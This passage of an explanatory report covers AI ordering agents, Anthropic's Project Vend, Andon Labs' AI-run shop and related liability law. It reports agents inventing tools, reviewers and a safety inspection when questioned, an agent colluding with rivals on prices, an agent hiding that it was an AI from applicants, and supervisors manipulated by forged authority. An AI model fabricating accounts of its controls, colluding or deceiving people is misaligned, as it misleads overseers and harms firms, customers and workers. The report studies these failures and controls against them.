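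Giving every agent the current week's customer demand also cut costs, by 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini. A five-week history with an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone.

Sharing stock levels often made the agents' bullwhip effect worse. With human players, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found in 2006 that sharing stock information reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts. A firm therefore can't assume that a report that helps its planners will help an agent.

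Instructions need testing as well. When Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with a more specific goal that named the costs of stock and late orders, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. In their detailed results, however, GPT-5 mini's average cost rose from 2,142 to 2,620 and the Qwen model's rose from 728 to 1,236, which contradicts their description of the effect on advanced models as negligible.

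Reinforcement learning produced the largest improvement. The researchers ran batches of simulated games with random demand. For each order, they added up the firm's subsequent costs and compared them with the same firm's costs after that week's order in the other games. They then adjusted the model to make the orders that led to lower costs more likely. They trained one shared model on all four firms' results, then used four copies of it to run the chain, each with only its own firm's information.

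The next table compares this training with the cap for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game. The costs with a cap are calculated from the percentage reductions the paper reports.

| | Average cost | Worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The cap made the agents about as consistent as the training did and achieved more than half of the saving. This is encouraging for a firm that uses a closed model and can't retrain it, provided the firm can forecast demand well enough to set the cap.

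The training worked only when the firms learned together. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the four models did worse than the untrained one. A retailer that owns its warehouses could pool the costs of its shops and depots, but an independent brewery may not want to reveal its costs to the shops that buy from it.

### From the game to a real warehouse

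The Beer Game has one product, fixed delivery times and a single change in demand, from four cases a week to eight. Real buyers also deal with promotions, minimum orders, late lorries and goods that spoil. In the simulation, copies of one model ran all four firms, whereas a shop that installs an ordering agent today will probably buy from suppliers with human planners, who may phone to check an order ten times the usual size. The simulation is good evidence that agents can be erratic and that delays can enlarge their errors, but its costs and percentages won't apply to a real firm.

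A firm would also want to compare an agent with the ordering formula it already uses, rather than with students. A common one is the base-stock rule:

order = target stock − stock on hand − stock already on the way,

or zero if the result is negative. With a target of 300 cases, 180 on hand and 90 on the way, the rule orders 30. An agent that forgot the stock on the way would order 120.

Alibaba has built this rule into an AI system that orders stock for its Tmall shopping site. A neural network sets the target for each product, and the rule subtracts the stock that the company already has or has ordered. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 the system has handled every combination of product and warehouse that Alibaba manages, more than one million in all. The system is not a language model, and it learned from past sales through reinforcement learning.

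In April 2025, after most products had moved to the new system, imported goods spent one day less in stock on average, and domestic goods two days less. Products ran out about as often as before. Alibaba estimates that the new system reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, or 7 per cent, and saves about 13 million yuan a year in financing costs. These figures compare real results with a simulation of the old system, and several of the researchers work for Alibaba. In an earlier trial, time in stock fell by more than nine days, but the company had picked products with obvious stock problems, some of which might have improved anyway.

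The built-in rules seem to matter a great deal. In tests on past data, Xie and colleagues removed the base-stock rule and another that ties orders to recent and forecast demand. The share of days on which a product ran out rose by about 10 percentage points, and goods stayed in stock six days longer.

Another Chinese retailer, JD.com, tested a small neural network trained on the decisions of a conventional ordering model. For a month from 1 September 2025, the network ordered stock for 331 snack and cake products. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *ORPR* that, compared with JD.com's existing system, storage costs were about 30 per cent lower, stock sold about five days faster and availability improved by 2.29 per cent. JD.com employees also took part in this study. A one-month test on snacks and cakes provides little evidence of how the network would perform during a Christmas peak.

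Both companies' results concern their own stock, so they don't show whether suppliers received steadier orders. They are also weak evidence for letting a language model choose quantities, since neither system uses one. Microsoft has given its supply-chain planners a language model for the more limited job of answering "what if" questions. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) reports that it is about 90 per cent accurate with GPT-4, which would be too low for orders that nobody checks. Retailers are beginning to use AI to decide what to order, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), though some of the companies selling these tools have only recently started working with US retailers.

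*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) sensibly divides the work between a language model and a conventional method that people can check. The model asks staff for facts that rarely appear in a database, such as whether customers will wait for an out-of-stock item, and the conventional method calculates the order. The same facts would then always produce the same order, which voting did not achieve. The model could still misunderstand an answer, so the buyer should confirm the facts before the order is calculated.

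Whichever method a firm chooses, it should compare how much its orders vary with how much its sales vary. If weekly sales typically vary by 10 cases and weekly orders by 30, the ratio is 3, and the supplier faces swings three times as large as those in the shop. Buying in bulk explains some of that. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as stock managers, uses a similar ratio between neighbouring firms in the supply chain to measure the bullwhip effect. If the firm's ratio rises after an agent takes over, it should look for orders that ignored stock already on the way, and ask the supplier whether it has started holding extra stock or charging more because of the swings.

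## Putting an agent in charge of a shop

A firm can check an ordering agent's decisions against a formula. An agent that runs a whole shop is harder to check, because it also sets prices, handles money and manages staff, and its decisions may matter months later. In two experiments, agents have run shops with real goods and customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, worked on both.

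### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves.

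Claudius found suppliers of unusual goods quickly and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed, for reasons nobody fully understood, to be a person who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

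An employee pointed out to Claudius that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop's full history did not fit in Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once, so Claudius had to keep notes. A note about discounts helps only if the agent reads it before answering the next customer who asks for a discount.

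### Better tools and a supervisor

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says the stock system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could set itself reminders and create payment links to collect money before ordering. It also had to research the price and delivery time of any new product before giving a quote.

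The required research was among the most useful changes. Prices rose and delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

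The other main addition was a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After it was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half.

Those figures make the supervisor look stricter than it was. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $10 item costs the shop $10, which is as much as it saves by refusing ten 10 per cent discounts on items at that price. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have started making money despite the supervisor. A firm testing a similar arrangement should add up all the revenue its agents give away, including refunds and store credits.

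### Why the supervisor made the same mistakes

Seymour Cash, the agent that supervised Claudius, used the same underlying model. Anthropic suspects that many of their errors came from their training to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. Seymour Cash was therefore likely to approve the same requests that Claudius would.

Suppose a shop agent accepts one bad request in ten. If a supervisor also accepts one in ten, and its errors are independent of the agent's, only one bad request in 100 gets past both. If the supervisor makes exactly the same errors, one in ten still gets through, and the second agent adds cost without stopping any more bad requests.

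Using a different company's model for the supervisor might reduce the overlap, but probably wouldn't remove it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines and six language models, reports that all its agents tried very hard to please customers, often in ways that hurt the business. A supervisor is more likely to help if it has information the first agent lacks, such as the week's total refunds, or if it applies a fixed rule. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to set any price with a margin below 50 per cent, a rule that software at the till could have enforced without relying on either agent's judgement.

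The two agents also made each other's messages worse. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs found that agents' language tended to become more exaggerated as they talked to one another, and that in extreme cases they stopped using their tools efficiently. When its staff took more than half an hour to handle some refunds, one chief-executive agent filled its notes with warnings of a nuclear payment apocalypse. Anthropic eventually reduced the rambling with firmer instructions. In a simpler design, the supervisor would receive only a form with the item, cost and proposed price, and return only an approval or a refusal.

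A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, worked better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

### An illegal onion contract

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal.

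The contract would have been a bad idea even if the law had allowed it. The shop would have owed the customer $60 if onions were $0.80 a pound and received $60 if they were $0.50, and it wasn't charging anything for taking that risk. Both agents seem to have treated the request as an ordinary sourcing job, since they looked up suppliers and a typical price. The research step that had improved Claudius's quotes didn't help here, because it covered price and delivery but not whether the shop should offer such a contract.

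A list of forbidden deals would probably not have helped either, because few people would think to include onions. It is safer to list the few kinds of contract the agent may make, such as selling goods that are in stock or that the customer has already paid for. The software would pass anything else to a person. This would delay some harmless requests, but a snack shop should get few proposals for financial contracts.

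### A false election result

The supervisor got its name after a staff vote. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The experimenters had to restore the intended agent to the role.

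Claudius counted votes that it had not received, and it confused a vote on a name with a vote on who should be in charge. It could already create online forms, so it could have collected one vote from each employee's account. The second error needs a stronger remedy, because a better count would not stop an agent from misunderstanding the question. The record of who has authority should be in a file that the agent can read but not change, so that nothing said in a chat can alter it.

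Customers exploited a similar weakness at another machine, where the agent could see only people's display names. Someone copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve every purchase. Checking each account's unique identifier would have exposed the impostor earlier.

Anthropic then gave reporters at the Wall Street Journal control of Claudius, so that people outside the company could test the setups from both phases. The newspaper reported in December 2025 that the shop went more than $1,000 into debt after giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. Once the supervisor was in place, a reporter used forged board documents to suspend its powers, and prices dropped to zero again. The supervisor failed to protect the shop because it also accepted claims about authority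 from the people it was supposed to resist.

### Andon Market

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Its agent, Luna, uses Claude models. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

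Several of Luna's mistakes were the kind that simple limits catch. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares up for sale. It also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because the location menu was in alphabetical order. Claudius could not pay suppliers directly, so a person saw each purchase first, but Luna had a payment card. A quantity limit on supplies, or a manager's approval for unusual orders, would probably have stopped the toilet cover order.

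The staffing problems were more serious because they affected people's work and pay. Luna lost the rota the day after the shop opened and had to email every employee asking someone to come in. It offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that saying so would put off good candidates. It also paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired, according to Success. Something other than sex, such as experience, may explain the difference, but a fixed pay rate for each job would have prevented it.

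The shop also depended on Luna being available. Customers order by talking to the agent on a telephone. In June two doctors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take any payment, including cash. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. If staff had been able to operate a till without Luna, the employee could have completed the sale in a minute.

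Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop has made sales but no profit. Its bank balance fell by $38,814, from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Rent is $7,500 a month, so five months of it would account for $37,500 of the drop. Either sales covered nearly all the stock and wages, which seems unlikely, or Andon Labs pays some of the costs from elsewhere. The balance alone is therefore a poor measure of how well Luna runs the shop.

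### Who dismissed the late employee

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. By its own account, people played a large part in the decision. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the company as writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision at all.

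The table combines that report with those of The Next Web and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote an attendance policy | Luna |
| Lost track of the policy while the lateness continued | Luna |
| Told Luna to look for the policy | Andon Labs |
| Recommended a formal warning | Luna |
| Told Luna about earlier warnings and asked whether the employee was still a good fit | Andon Labs |
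| Recommended dismissal, and that a person should do it in a conversation | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee | Andon Labs |

Luna first recommended a warning. It recommended dismissal only after a person supplied new information and asked a leading question. Calling the dismissal Luna's decision overstates its role, though it could have repeated its first advice.

The accounts also disagree about the warnings. The Next Web says Luna gave the employee months of warnings and extra training. But Andon Labs would not have needed to mention the warnings if Luna had issued and tracked them itself. TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, says that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Anyone defending this dismissal would want one complete record showing who issued each warning.

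Luna found the policy when someone told it to look, so the policy was still in storage, but nothing had prompted Luna to look for it when the employee arrived late. A bigger memory would not necessarily fix this. Ordinary software could compare each arrival with the rota, count the late ones and show the agent the relevant rule every time. According to TechFeed, the handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. If those three arrivals were unexcused and fell within 30 days, a simple counter would have flagged them by then.

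Luna remained lenient after moving to a newer model. In July, another employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and said that most would have made the same choice. If the replay included the prompts from staff, it tested whether the models would agree to a dismissal, not whether they would have noticed the lateness.

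The shop has a monitor that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. This works better for catching forbidden actions, such as insulting a customer, than for catching omissions. Seventeen late arrivals, for example, produce no offending message from Luna for the monitor to flag. To catch omissions, a monitor needs a list of what should have happened by now, such as a warning after the third late arrival or a rota for tomorrow.

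Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said that a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner, and that the agent was no more ruthless than a person. One member of staff told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had. Others described working for an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Lenient management can also harm colleagues, who may have to cover for someone who is late.

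Andon Labs employs all the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that, "For now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This arrangement protected the staff more than anything in Luna's software did. An ordinary employer that copied the agent without the human review could also break legal limits on automated dismissal.

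### Agents that agree on prices

Agents can also pursue profit too aggressively. Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents manage competing vending machines and can email one another. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to charge matching prices and then congratulated itself. Each agent had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and an agreement on prices served that goal.

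A simulation with such blunt instructions doesn't show how often this would happen between real shops. Project Vend's machines had no AI-run competitors, so they provide no evidence either way. But the result suggests that telling an over-generous agent to care more about profit may replace one problem with another. The firm should state in the instructions that the agent may not discuss prices with competitors, and the email system should block messages to them.

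Blocking messages between pricing agents may not stop them from keeping prices high. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed in simulations that fairly simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each program learned that if it cut its price, the other would too. A shop's owner should therefore check the prices themselves, especially if they stay high after costs fall. The owner should also require the agent to record a reason for each price change, based on the shop's own costs and sales.

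### Which controls worked

Human approval of purchases has the best record in these trials. Besides the MacBooks, it stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget. It worked because a person saw the action before it took effect, but this kind of review takes a lot of staff time. Andon Labs said in 2025 that it could check almost every customer conversation by hand only because its network was small.

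An agent that needs approval for purchases can still give away goods and store credit. One agent ran a promotion in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and by its own estimate took orders for about $493,000 of goods in return for $40. The orders were cancelled after someone questioned the finances. A rule against selling below cost would have blocked them immediately. The same agent also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 with the credit. The rule would not have caught that sale because store credit has no purchase cost to compare with the price, so credit needs its own limit.

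Monitoring by other agents was less dependable. Andon Labs had oversight agents read short, overlapping sections of the messages and report obvious misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, it did not give them the full history, so they often couldn't tell whether an agent's statement was true. A reasoning model later read longer sections and could find problems that developed more slowly, but too late to prevent them.

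Asking an agent about its own controls sometimes produced false answers. One agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5, described a tool that filled an online shopping basket for a person to approve. When Andon Labs doubted that the tool existed, the agent invented a name and technical details for it. Another agent claimed that a four-person team reviewed every price change, and it made up the four names. The same model also made up a safety inspection that had found no fire hazards. An auditor should take records of such controls directly from the system that created them.

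For the same reason, Luna's claims about its independence are weak evidence. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input. The dismissal shows why the number of decisions matters less than who initiated the important ones.

The organisations reporting these results also have an interest in them, because Anthropic makes the models and Andon Labs benefits from attention to its experiments. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose except to market the company. Both organisations have nevertheless published embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more credible than a list of successes would be. Their claims of improvement deserve more caution, because neither ran a similar shop with a human manager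 for comparison.

The trials were also small. By August 2025 Andon Labs' seven machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods in total, and there has been one dismissal. Many of the customers were technology workers who enjoyed tricking the agents, so an ordinary shop might see fewer attempts. But it might also attract people who would keep quiet about a trick that worked so they could repeat it.

A firm that runs its own trial can get better evidence by giving comparable shops to human managers and to agents, with the same budget and costs. It should log every time staff prompt, correct or rescue the agent, and how many minutes each takes. If the agent's shop makes $500 more a month but needs 40 hours of a manager's time, it is probably losing money.

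## Meeting legal duties and deciding who answers for harm

Andon Labs ran Luna's shop and employed its staff, so a dismissed employee knew whom to hold responsible. A warehouse robot usually involves more firms. One company trains the model, another builds the robot, a third installs it and a fourth runs the site, while an agency may employ the people who work beside the robot. Each firm can have its own legal duties, and several may be liable for the same injury.

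### A fall after an update

Suppose a humanoid robot carries totes in a warehouse. On Monday night the robot maker sends it an update that includes a new movement model from another company. On Tuesday an agency worker walks up to the robot. The safety controller triggers a stop, but the robot loses its balance and falls on her, breaking her wrist.

The new model may have made the robot lean too far when carrying a full tote, or the update may have changed how it balances. The robot may also have needed longer to stop than the installer had allowed for. If the stopping time rose from 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would get 1.1 metres closer before the robot stopped. A previously adequate separation distance would then be too short, although nobody on site had changed it.

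| Party | Possible failure | Records it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Released a model whose movements the robot can't recover from | Test results for the old and new versions, and the limits it gave the robot maker |
| Robot maker | Sent the update without testing stops with a full tote | Risk assessment, stop tests with the same software, and a list of robots that received it |
| Installer | Set a separation distance that ignored falls | Site layout, measured stopping distances and settings at handover |
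| Site operator | Put the robot back to work without retesting it | Retest results, the robot's log, near misses and staff training |
| Employment agency | Sent the worker without asking about the robots | The site's safety information, her training and her assigned tasks |

An April 2026 article on Mondaq warns firms to settle in their contracts and policies whether the operator, manufacturer or installer would be accountable for such an injury. But contracts settle only part of this question, because the injured worker did not sign them.

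### Compensation in the European Union

The worker's best option in the EU may be a product liability claim, because she would not have to show that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous law unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new one. A firm with older robots should therefore record the date and content of every major update.

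The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it is sold separately or inside a robot. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the cause was software or an update under its control, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult if testing how the robot stops with a full tote would have revealed it.

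The worker must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is hard when the robot uses a neural network. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if the robot failed to meet mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A robot that falls on someone has probably malfunctioned in this way. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions, but will need good records to do so.

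The robot maker is liable for the whole robot, including the model it integrated, and the model supplier is also liable if its model made the robot defective. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative are liable too. An installer or site operator counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. A site operator that retrains the movement model on its own goods could count as a manufacturer under this rule.

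The site's failure to retest the robot would not reduce what the maker owes the worker, although her own carelessness might. The site may still have broken workplace safety law. A separate EU directive from 1991 makes a firm that uses agency workers responsible for the health and safety conditions of their work, and national law may give the agency duties as well. In Germany, statutory accident insurance would pay the worker and largely prevent her from suing her employer, but the insurer could seek repayment from the robot maker.

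### Dividing the cost by contract

If a court awards the worker €200,000 against the robot maker and the model supplier, she can collect all of it from either one. If the maker pays, and its contract with the site makes the site responsible for 40 per cent of losses after a skipped stop test, the maker can in principle recover €80,000 from the site. The contract can't reduce the worker's award or require her to claim from the site first, because the directive bars contract terms that limit liability towards an injured person.

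A robot maker may also have agreed not to recover money from a small software supplier. The directive allows this if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The robot maker would then bear the supplier's share, so a buyer should check that the maker has enough insurance.

Contracts matter most for losses that the directive doesn't cover. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the site couldn't use it to claim for crushed stock or a day's lost work. Mondaq's article notes that few robot suppliers commit to uptime targets and response times that reflect what a breakdown costs the customer. It also warns that standard contracts often give suppliers broad rights over a site's data. After a fall, the most important data may be on the maker's servers, so the contract should require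 the maker to preserve the log and give the site a full copy within about a day.

The contract should also require notice of each update, so the site has time to retest the robot. It could let the site delay ordinary updates but not urgent safety ones. A site that wants to refuse a safety update should stop the robot until the fault is fixed.

### EU rules before a robot goes on sale

Machinery law sets requirements that apply before any harm occurs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Older guides may give the original date of 14 January, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers have no transition period in which they can choose between the old and new rules.

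Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must keep its technical file for at least ten years, and give authorities the source code in that file if they need it to check safety. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the rules, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and tell the authorities immediately if there is a risk to safety. After Tuesday's fall, the manufacturer would have to consider every robot that had received the update.

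Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. A camera system that keeps learning to detect people would fall into this category. It is less clear whether the category covers a neural network that stops learning before it goes on sale. A buyer should ask a supplier that has skipped the outside assessment to explain why in writing.

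Under the regulation, a physical or digital change to a robot is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires certain new protections, such as measures to keep the machine stable. If a site installs another company's movement model and the robot then needs extra protection against falls, the site would probably take on a manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer's own planned update would not count as a substantial modification, though the manufacturer remains responsible for it.

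The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market from that day |
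| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in other regulated products, and the deadline for equivalent rules on machinery |

Besides changing the date, the 2026 amendments mean that most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should therefore need one assessment instead of two, but that this depends on what the Commission writes. A humanoid robot sold in 2027 will still have to meet the general machinery requirements, which already cover software and autonomous systems.

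The 2026 amendments also clarify that AI meant only to improve performance or convenience does not have a safety function just because it is inside a machine. But the definition of a safety component still includes any part whose failure endangers people, so a movement model may still fall under the rules even if its supplier calls it a productivity tool.

A high-risk system on the market before its compliance deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. A staff-scheduling system bought in 2028 may therefore never have had to meet the new requirements, so buyers should ask when the first unit went on sale.

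### Workplace duties in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires US employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This general duty matters for humanoid robots because OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no specific standard for them. To prove a breach, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible precaution would have reduced it.

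Voluntary standards can provide much of that proof. OSHA can't normally penalise a firm just for ignoring a voluntary standard, but it can use the standard as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard and had a practical way to reduce it. The standard for balancing robots is unfinished, so a firm's own records may supply that evidence instead. Three near misses in a site's log would show that its managers knew the robot could fall. The same log could also show that the site acted on earlier warnings, which gives managers a reason to keep one even though it could be used against them.

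OSHA generally treats the agency and the site as joint employers of a temporary worker, and neither can contract away its duties to the other. The injured worker would usually receive workers' compensation, insurance that pays without proof of fault but generally bars her from suing her employer. In many states, she could not sue the site either.

She could still bring a product liability claim against the robot maker under state law. She might argue that the robot's design was defective, that this unit differed from the intended design, or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. In many states, a design claim depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Her lawyer might argue that a robot with wheels would have been safer on a flat warehouse floor. US courts disagree about whether software sold separately is a product, but that matters less when the software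 is part of a robot.

### California's law on automated dismissal

In September 2026 California enacted a law that, from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer can't use it.

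The employer must also give the employee a written notice that it relied primarily on the system, with the name or contact details of a person who can explain the decision. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The law also covers labour contractors, so an agency that dismisses a picker because of a productivity score could have the same duties as the warehouse. The penalty of $500 per violation is small, though public prosecutors can seek other remedies.

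If this law had applied to Luna's recommendation in August 2026, Andon Labs could have cited its staff's part in the decision, but it would have had to prove that they took part. If the company had relied primarily on Luna, a person would have needed other evidence of the lateness, because Luna's record was incomplete.

### When an agent's agreement binds the firm

An AI agent's purchase can bind a US firm even if nobody at the firm read the contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract without any person reviewing their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract only because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. A firm that gives an agent access to its ordering system will find it hard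 to deny that the agent's orders are attributable to the firm.

The agent may also bind the firm when it exceeds an internal limit that the supplier doesn't know about. If the fan-heater agent accepted an order above its cap and no outside software blocked it, the supplier could reasonably believe the firm had agreed. The firm can reduce this risk by telling suppliers in writing that orders above $15,000 are invalid without a named manager's confirmation.

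A mistaken price does not necessarily cancel a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market almost without orders. B2C2's trading program then sold about 309 ether at 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the normal price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, which the court held was a breach of contract.

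Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made an obvious mistake. The majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known, because his program always did what he had written it to do. He had included the extreme price as a fallback for an empty market and had not foreseen buyers trading at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the sales would immediately have recognised a serious error.

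The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the price it accepts. A court might instead consider what the people who deployed the agent knew, or what its messages show. A person who knowingly accepts an absurd offer, such as the customer who tried to buy a Tesla Cybertruck from a vending agent for $1, is in a weak position. But a supplier that receives an order for 4,000 heaters instead of 400 may have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the buyer will probably have to pay or negotiate a cancellation.

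### New AI rules or existing law

Supporters of AI-specific rules argue that older laws miss some of the ways these systems fail. The 2026 EU amendments list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks the AI Act addresses. A machinery inspector might check a robot's brakes without asking whether its training images included people in wheelchairs. Liability law also applies only after an injury, and only if the injured person can afford to bring a claim.

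Opponents argue that separate AI rules duplicate existing ones and cover harmless tools. The EU partly accepted this argument when it moved AI requirements for machines into machinery law to avoid overlaps. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected similarly when he vetoed an earlier bill on dismissals in 2025. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom said the bill would impose notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", and that he wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

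Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the earlier bill, returned with a new version intended to prevent abuses by requiring human oversight. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) described the bill as the first of its kind in the country. Newsom signed the new version, which no longer covers hiring, promotion or independent contractors and requires notice only after a decision, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

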